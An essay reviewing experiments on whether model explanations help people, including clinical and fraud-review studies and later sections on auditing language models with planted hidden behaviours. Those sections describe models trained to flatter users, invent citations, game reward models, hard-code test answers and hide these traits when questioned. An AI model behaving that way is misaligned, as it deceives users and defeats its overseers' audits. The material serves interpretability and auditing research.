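Comparing a machine's explanations with ones written by people can show whether any explanation would help with the task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged, with a model's help, whether book and beer reviews were positive. The machine's explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Explanations written by experts changed it by 0, so better machine explanations would probably not have helped either.

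The test cases have to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would have done very well. The choice of outcome can be just as misleading. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* sensibly compared real explanations with shuffled ones, but its score combined the accuracy of the insulin dose with the clinician's confidence. Confidence can rise when performance does not, as happened among fraud analysts.

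### Clinicians with deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations expose bias in a randomized experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They diagnosed the first two patients without help, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Of the participants, 226 were randomly assigned to see explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

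Some of the predictions came from a standard model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, describe a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. For a biased model it highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. Unaided, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements, and the model's help changed this as follows:

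| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians who ignored the biased models would have stayed at about 73% accuracy. Explanations that made them disregard the advice would therefore have prevented the full 11.3-point loss, but the explanations prevented only 2.2 points of it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the heatmaps obvious and had expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model.

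This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model, but weaker evidence against explanations in general, because the heatmap does not show that the model is using age. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area lay outside the lungs, realize that bone density had nothing to do with the diagnosis, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. The old pneumonia rule about asthma was in words, which left the reader much less to work out. A sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia in anyone over 80" might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

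The clinicians were also diagnosing a series of patients in an online survey, not searching a model for faults. People who priced apartments with a readable formula missed its mistakes under similar conditions. Jabbour recommends validating models carefully and finding their biases before hospitals use them, which is close to what London proposed.

Other medical studies have had mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with an AI system. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In two studies, clinicians trusted the system less after seeing explanations for its incorrect advice, so an explanation can sometimes reveal that a prediction is wrong.

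### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments on credit card fraud show how much the details of a realistic study matter. An online retailer uses a model to give each order a risk score. The system automatically approves low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, and human analysts review most of the rest. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three of these analysts to review real past orders in three stages. The analysts saw only the order details in the first stage. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation listing the six features that contributed most to the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

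The analysts judged 62% of the orders correctly without the score and 51% with it. Half the orders were fraudulent, so 51% is about what guessing would achieve. When explanations were added to the score, the analysts judged 57% to 60% correctly. The abstract presents this as an improvement over the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant, which the original results do not support.

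Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new orders. They used 500 orders in each condition instead of 200 or 300, kept the true fraud rate of 15%, and let analysts pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

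Their measure of success was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose:

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders refused + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

A legitimate order counts as four times its value because the customer is expected to spend three times the order's value on later purchases. Refusing the order loses half of the present sale and a tenth of the future ones, or 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

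This measure can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose there are 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time and loses $4,500 of a possible $34,000, or 13%. A second analyst, who catches 10 of the frauds but refuses 20 honest customers, is right only 75% of the time but loses $3,100, or 9%.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | Accuracy in the repeat | Revenue lost in the repeat | Seconds per order in the repeat |
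|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

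In the repeat, the score saved the analysts 28 seconds per order. Each order passed to a senior colleague counts as ten extra minutes, and the score reduced the share of such orders from 5.9% to 2.2%, which would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy or lost revenue, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

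The analysts could tell the difference, however. They were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 27% to 36% with real explanations, and they rated the available information much lower when the explanation was a sham. Their results did not improve when they felt surer or worsen when they rated the information lower.

The explanations may have done some harm. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and about 39% with LIME. With roughly 75 fraudulent orders in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the drop could be chance or a serious loss. Only three analysts took part, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the shams last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which would have made the shams look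 less harmful.

One suggested reason the explanations didn't help is that the model may rely on the same signals as the analysts, in which case a list of its main features gives them more to read but no new information. In interviews, the analysts said the explanations directed their attention to parts of the order, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

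### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

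An earlier analysis by the same team had found no such association. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. The team advised researchers to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

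The newer result deserves more weight for current systems, but it doesn't establish that explanations caused the gains. Experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in their tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Generative models also give a different kind of explanation. When a language model gives reasons for a diagnosis, it may teach the doctor some medicine without revealing how it reached its answer. This benefit to the doctor isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful or that it would expose a fault in the model.

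Feedback on how their decisions turned out may also affect how well people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, the person and AI together tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. Feedback might teach people which explanations accompany bad advice, though the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

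People also need to know something about the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

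### How much an explanation could be worth

When explanations fail to improve decisions, the explanations may be bad, people may use them badly, or the decisions may have little room to improve. Guo and colleagues use decision theory to separate these possibilities. A decision problem consists of the possible states of the world, their probabilities, the available actions and a payoff for each combination of action and state.

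Suppose a model's advice is right 80% of the time. Following right advice gains 2, following wrong advice loses 10, and ignoring the advice gives 0. Someone who always follows it loses an average of 0.4 per case (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4), so without further information it is best to ignore it. If an explanation always reveals when the advice is wrong, people can follow only the right advice and gain an average of 1.6 per case (0.8 × 2).

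| Policy | Average payoff | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all advice | −0.4 | 80% |
| Ignore all advice | 0 | 20% |
| Follow the advice unless the explanation reveals an error | 1.6 | 100% |

An explanation can therefore add at most 1.6 to the payoff of the best policy without one. People who always follow the advice get −0.4 however good the explanation is. Ranking the policies by accuracy would again be wrong, because always following the advice produces four times as many right decisions as never following it but a lower payoff.

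To be useful, an explanation has to change what people should do. People should follow the advice only if it is right more than 10/12, or 83.3%, of the time. An explanation that identified cases in which the advice was right 83% of the time would be informative but not useful, because people should still ignore the advice in those cases.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. R stands for the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each piece of information accompanies each state and always chooses the best action:

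theoretic value = R(case details) − R(no information about the case)

human-complementary value = R(case details) − R(people's decisions without the explanation)

behavioural value = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the details of each case perfectly. In the example it is 1.6, if the details show when the advice is wrong. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that cannot be obtained from people's own decisions alone. Suppose a doctor without an explanation spots half of the wrong advice and never rejects right advice. The doctor's payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.6. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the doctor's decisions could do no better, so the human-complementary value is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0.

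The behavioural value has to be measured in an experiment. If the doctor with an explanation rejects three quarters of the wrong advice but also a tenth of the right advice, the payoff is 0.72 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.94. The explanation adds 0.34, about a third of what was available. For people who follow the advice regardless, the behavioural value is 0, although the full 1.6 was available to them.

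The behavioural value can even exceed the theoretic value. Someone who followed all the advice before getting a perfect explanation, and then uses that explanation perfectly, goes from −0.4 to 1.6, a gain of 2. But telling this person to ignore the advice would have gained them 0.4. Guo and colleagues see such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

They also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the case details and the prediction, because the explanation is calculated from those two things and adds no information about the case. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people do not fully use the information they already have. This assumption is often reasonable, and it means researchers can look for room for improvement before they build or test any explanation.

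In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments, the room for improvement varied a great deal between tasks. Without help, people spotting fake hotel reviews did little better than someone who knew only how common fakes were. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a margin of error of 3 or 4 points, so much of the benefit may not have depended on what the explanation contained. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations added little to the information people had already used. Guo and colleagues conclude that a small trial without explanations could have shown in advance that the explanations would fail.

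Information in an explanation can also go unused. In another test, a language model stood in for a person and used the features of a sparse autoencoder to judge whether a classifier had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised the language model's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five features raised it by 4 points.

An important limitation for the argument from incompleteness is that all three quantities assume a complete formalization, since they require a payoff for every outcome and a record of what was true in each case. In the records behind the pneumonia model, asthmatics rarely died. If researchers scored decisions against those records, a doctor who kept asthmatics in hospital because an explanation had revealed the model's strange rule would appear to be wasting beds, and the explanation would have a negative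 value. Guo and colleagues suggest trying a range of payoffs when the right one is unclear, but this does not correct the records. Any study that scores decisions against existing data has the same weakness, even if it is realistic in other respects.

### Whether cheaper tests predict these results

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to predict their results with cheaper tests. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues examined two such tests in 2020, asking people to predict a model's output with the help of explanations and to rate the explanations. Neither result predicted how well the explanations helped people make an actual decision. In the apartment experiments, too, people did not make better estimates with a model that was easier to predict.

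Analysts' ratings were also a poor guide to their performance in the fraud experiments. The analysts in Jesus and colleagues' study rated TreeInterpreter most favourably but were least accurate with it, though the differences between methods were not significant. When the experiment was repeated, analysts were most confident in the decisions they made with LIME, and those decisions lost the most revenue.

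Another cheap test replaces the user with an algorithm that learns to do the task from the explanations. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied this to fraud review and found that the algorithm did better with TreeInterpreter and SHAP than with LIME when it could not see the order itself. LIME's explanations also matched the features analysts considered important slightly less closely. This agrees with the ranking of the methods by revenue loss in the human experiment. But the agreement is too weak to validate the simulation, because those losses did not differ significantly and random features did at least as well as any of the three methods.

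The sham explanations also allow a rough check on formal measures of faithfulness. Any sensible measure would rank SHAP far above a random list of features, so anyone relying on that measure would have expected SHAP to help the analysts more, but they did equally well with both. The SHAP explanations may still have been faithful but failed to help because they only listed what the analysts had already noticed.

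These findings are relevant to three questions that Doshi-Velez and Kim left open in 2017, when they wrote that the three levels of testing should inform one another. They asked which formal measures suit which real applications, what a simplified task must preserve from the real one, and what makes a formal measure a good guide to how well an explanation works for people.

The evidence is clearest about simplified tasks, which can evidently lose something essential even when professionals perform them on real data. The two fraud experiments used the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but the model's score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by 6 in the second. The fraud rate is a likely cause, because analysts who expect fraud to be rare will approve too many orders when half of them are fraudulent. But the number of orders and the available choices also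 changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The medical studies indicate that a simplified task also needs cases in which the advice is wrong.

There is less evidence about which formal measures predict how people respond. The response times in Lage and colleagues' study suggest that such measures should count new concepts as well as lines. The variety of features across explanations may matter too. In the first fraud experiment, LIME's most common feature appeared in 90% of its explanations, compared with 45% for TreeInterpreter, and the analysts were less inclined to say that LIME helped them decide faster. A measure of variety might therefore predict which explanations people like, but neither experiment shows that it predicts how well they decide.

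Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that researchers have made it too hard to match measures to applications by aiming at goals as broad as "trust" or "debugging". They compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray reveals a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but nobody expects either to provide an understanding of the patient's health. They propose that researchers and users first agree on a narrow problem, such as whether a model that detects one object in photographs relies on the presence of another, then choose methods that might reveal it, and then test whether they do. A formal measure is more likely to predict success at such a specific task. Researchers can also control whether a model relies on a particular object, so they can know the right answer before anyone sees an explanation.

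## Tests of whether explanations expose unknown flaws

Experiments are cleaner when the problem is narrow and agreed in advance, but the user then knows what to look for. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations to help with problems that nobody had thought to check. The most direct test is to plant a flaw in a model and give explanations to someone who doesn't know what the flaw is. If explanations expose gaps in a formalization, this person should find the flaw more often than someone without explanations. Because the experimenters planted the flaw, they can also check whether the person's answer is right, which researchers usually can't do.

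Jabbour and colleagues planted biases in the same way, but asked clinicians to diagnose patients. In other experiments, participants only judge the model.

### Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, trained image classifiers to rely on shortcuts. One network estimated age groups from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of every child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the shortcut to other images made it switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time. A normal network did so less than 10% of the time.

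Saliency maps were compared using a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On X-rays with the tag, the flawed network's gradient maps had an average similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the normal network's maps scored 0.56, even though that network ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. For the blurred background, none of the maps was reliable.

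Someone who doesn't know about the tag may also never inspect an image that contains it. On X-rays without the tag, gradient maps from the flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this situation, although by their own rule of thumb 0.37 is only a weak similarity. The difference is of little use to an engineer who has no normal network for comparison.

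They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and the others did not. The explanations were SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image; TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction; and a ranking of the most influential training images. The median ratings were:

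| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the flawed model one point lower than people who saw only predictions. But their typical rating was 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant doubted the model without rejecting it. Those who saw influential training images doubted the normal model just as much. Only people who received both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV needs a concept to test, so it is better suited to checking for a suspected flaw than to finding an unknown one.

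The flaw may be detectable in the explanations even if people miss it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used a classifier instead of a person to judge whether an explanation came from a flawed model. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. When the shortcut was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 80% of the time with heatmaps and 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps, it reached 84% even on pictures of the class associated with the square that did not contain the square.

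Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about a flaw that people cannot see. But their classifier was trained on explanations of 70 networks that had the flaw it was meant to detect. An engineer facing an unknown flaw has no such examples. The experiment shows that the information exists, but not that anyone could find it without already knowing the flaw.

### From human teams to AI auditors

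In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams search for a planted flaw in a language model. They trained the model to aim for high scores from its reward model, the system that rates its answers during training, and hid this objective from the teams. The objective is a planted version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's mismatched objective, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams used sparse autoencoders alongside several other techniques, so their success does not show how much the explanations contributed. Researchers also cannot repeat the test with the same people and different tools, because those people would already know the answer.

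AuditBench replaces the people with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to reveal its behaviour when asked, using a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

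The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned the target, sometimes with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran each of the 13 tool configurations 16 times on every target model, for a total of 896 attempts per configuration.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, then collected the target's continuations. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

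Five tools read or altered the model's internal activity. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Planted through | Training against disclosure | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
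| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The gain of 6.7 points is also somewhat uncertain. Chat alone had 224 attempts (14 × 16) on this group of models, so chance variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of up to about 3.6 points. In the hardest group, with conversations and the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

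Some individual results were much better than these averages. One model had learned from documents to be sceptical about AI regulation whenever the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. Explanations are supposed to expose gaps in this way, but two of the tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

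AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and an auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. A real auditor has to investigate each suspicion without knowing whether there is anything to find. Other work has the same limitation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes an auditing method based on how a model responds to a little further training, but does not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses flaws. The method also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so someone has to suspect it first.

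### Evidence that agents failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, quickly checking whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. A tool could pass this check and still not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

Agents often did not use the tools. One tool let the agent write the beginning of a text for the target to continue, but agents never tried it in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. Agents with this manual version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the automated version found reliably.

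Tools could also distract the agent. One tool gave it summaries of earlier conversations between an automated tester and the target. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. A tool that altered the target's activations to make it more honest had an even lower success rate, 22.3%, because the altered model often reported faults it did not have.

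Finally, agents had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One target model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The clinicians whose heatmaps highlighted bone density had a similar problem.

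Checking only the tool's output would have missed all three problems, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for testing explanations with their intended users also applies when the user is an AI agent. For the same reason, a failure in AuditBench may be due to the agent rather than the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues write that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### When a model's own account is missing or false

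If a model accurately describes its hidden rule when asked, a tool that reads its internals adds nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled what the models would disclose. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten input fields. In one invented scenario, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields.

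An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the model's decisions in 90 other cases. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit.

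Zhong and colleagues suggest that the gradient scores mostly reflected which fields affected the decision, while the other outputs mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input. A description can be accurate about what a network represents and still be useless for finding its rule. The result also partly supports the use of attributions, since they helped in exactly the cases where the model's own account was unreliable. But the agents knew they were looking for a decision rule and had a list of the fields, which made the task much easier than searching for an unknown flaw.

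### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

A flaw that researchers add through brief training may differ from one that develops on its own. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues on models given extra training on one narrow subject. The average difference between these models' activations and those of the original model was often enough to reveal the subject. Mixing unrelated data into the training made the subject harder to identify.

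Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and made most of the models with a given quirk show it about equally often, so any difference in how easily the tools found the quirk was unlikely to be due to its strength.

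Activation oracles and three other tools still usually found a quirk much more easily in some versions than in others, but the training method that made it easiest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Two patterns were clearer. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the original training data instead of adding them afterwards, and they were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

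The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. But AuditBench found a similar dependence on training in a model with 70 billion parameters. A tool's success rate on planted flaws therefore measures its performance on flaws planted in a particular way, and nobody knows which way produces flaws most like the ones that matter.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

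Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by using behaviours that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a language model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model searches the responses for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

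In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters a and b. When they were named "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference, so the names were the main cause.

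Each edit gives researchers a claim to check, for example that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points, count it as false if the rate moved by at most 15, and discard the cases in between. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so a single cut-off at 30 would have mislabelled many claims. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

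A predictor agent then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. It may also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed to describe activations in sentences. The scores below are AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, so 0.5 is guessing:

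| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more or fewer uses of the tools, and with the full set of 4,433 claims, including the vague or confounded ones that the researchers later removed. An AI system spent a night working to improve the instructions for each tool, but this did not improve the predictions either.

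The agents did take the tools into account. In one case, Gemma had wrongly said that a fragment of code was there to prevent a compiler from optimizing the program, and the agent had to predict whether Gemma would say the same about the fragment in isolation. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned compiler optimization throughout and never the surrounding code, so the agent raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did say the same. In another case, Gemma had chosen "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

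Karvonen and colleagues looked for a reason in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that the edited part caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the agent could infer from the conversation. The descriptions also made the agent more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

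### Why the two kinds of test might disagree

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with the "clear uplift" that such tools gave in games with planted flaws. That overstates the contrast, since in AuditBench the internal tools helped on average with only one of the four groups of models, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of them. But planted flaws are easier to find. If a model's activations represent submarines during a conversation about gardening, an agent only has to notice that the subject is out of place. The parameter names that misled Gemma were an ordinary part of the prompt, so an agent had to identify them as the cause among many other things.

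The rules of the CHIVE test exclude part of what makes a tool useful. Agents could read the model's activations but could not change them or ask the model questions. In AuditBench, the agent got only a lead about AI policy from the autoencoder, and confirmed it by questioning the model. Lindsey and colleagues also tested their account of the Dallas example by changing activations. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid such steps because an agent that can edit the prompt can run the experiment it is supposed to predict. As a result, nobody knows how high an agent could score without running the experiment.

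For the same reason, success on this test would have no direct use. Anyone who can run the model can rename the parameters and count the errors. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested. They regard failure on the proxy as a bad sign for these harder questions. That is reasonable, but the proxy may put the tools at a disadvantage, because all the causes it covers are in the prompt, where the agent can read them. Recognition that the model never mentioned would not appear in the conversation, so a description of the model's activations would have more to add.

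The test also differs more basically from a search for an unknown flaw, because the agent receives a specific claim about a specific behaviour. Somebody has already noticed that something is wrong and proposed a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and this test does not measure how well it does that.

Karvonen and colleagues reply with a small experiment. They took four behaviours whose causes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with the tool, and gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without its cause. For every behaviour, the model's first three guesses included the correct cause in at least six of ten attempts. One of the four was a model that answered an English prompt in Russian, because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The tool may therefore have added little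 once people had noticed the behaviour. But a model can guess the cause this way only after someone has described the behaviour, so this approach can't expose flaws that nobody has noticed.
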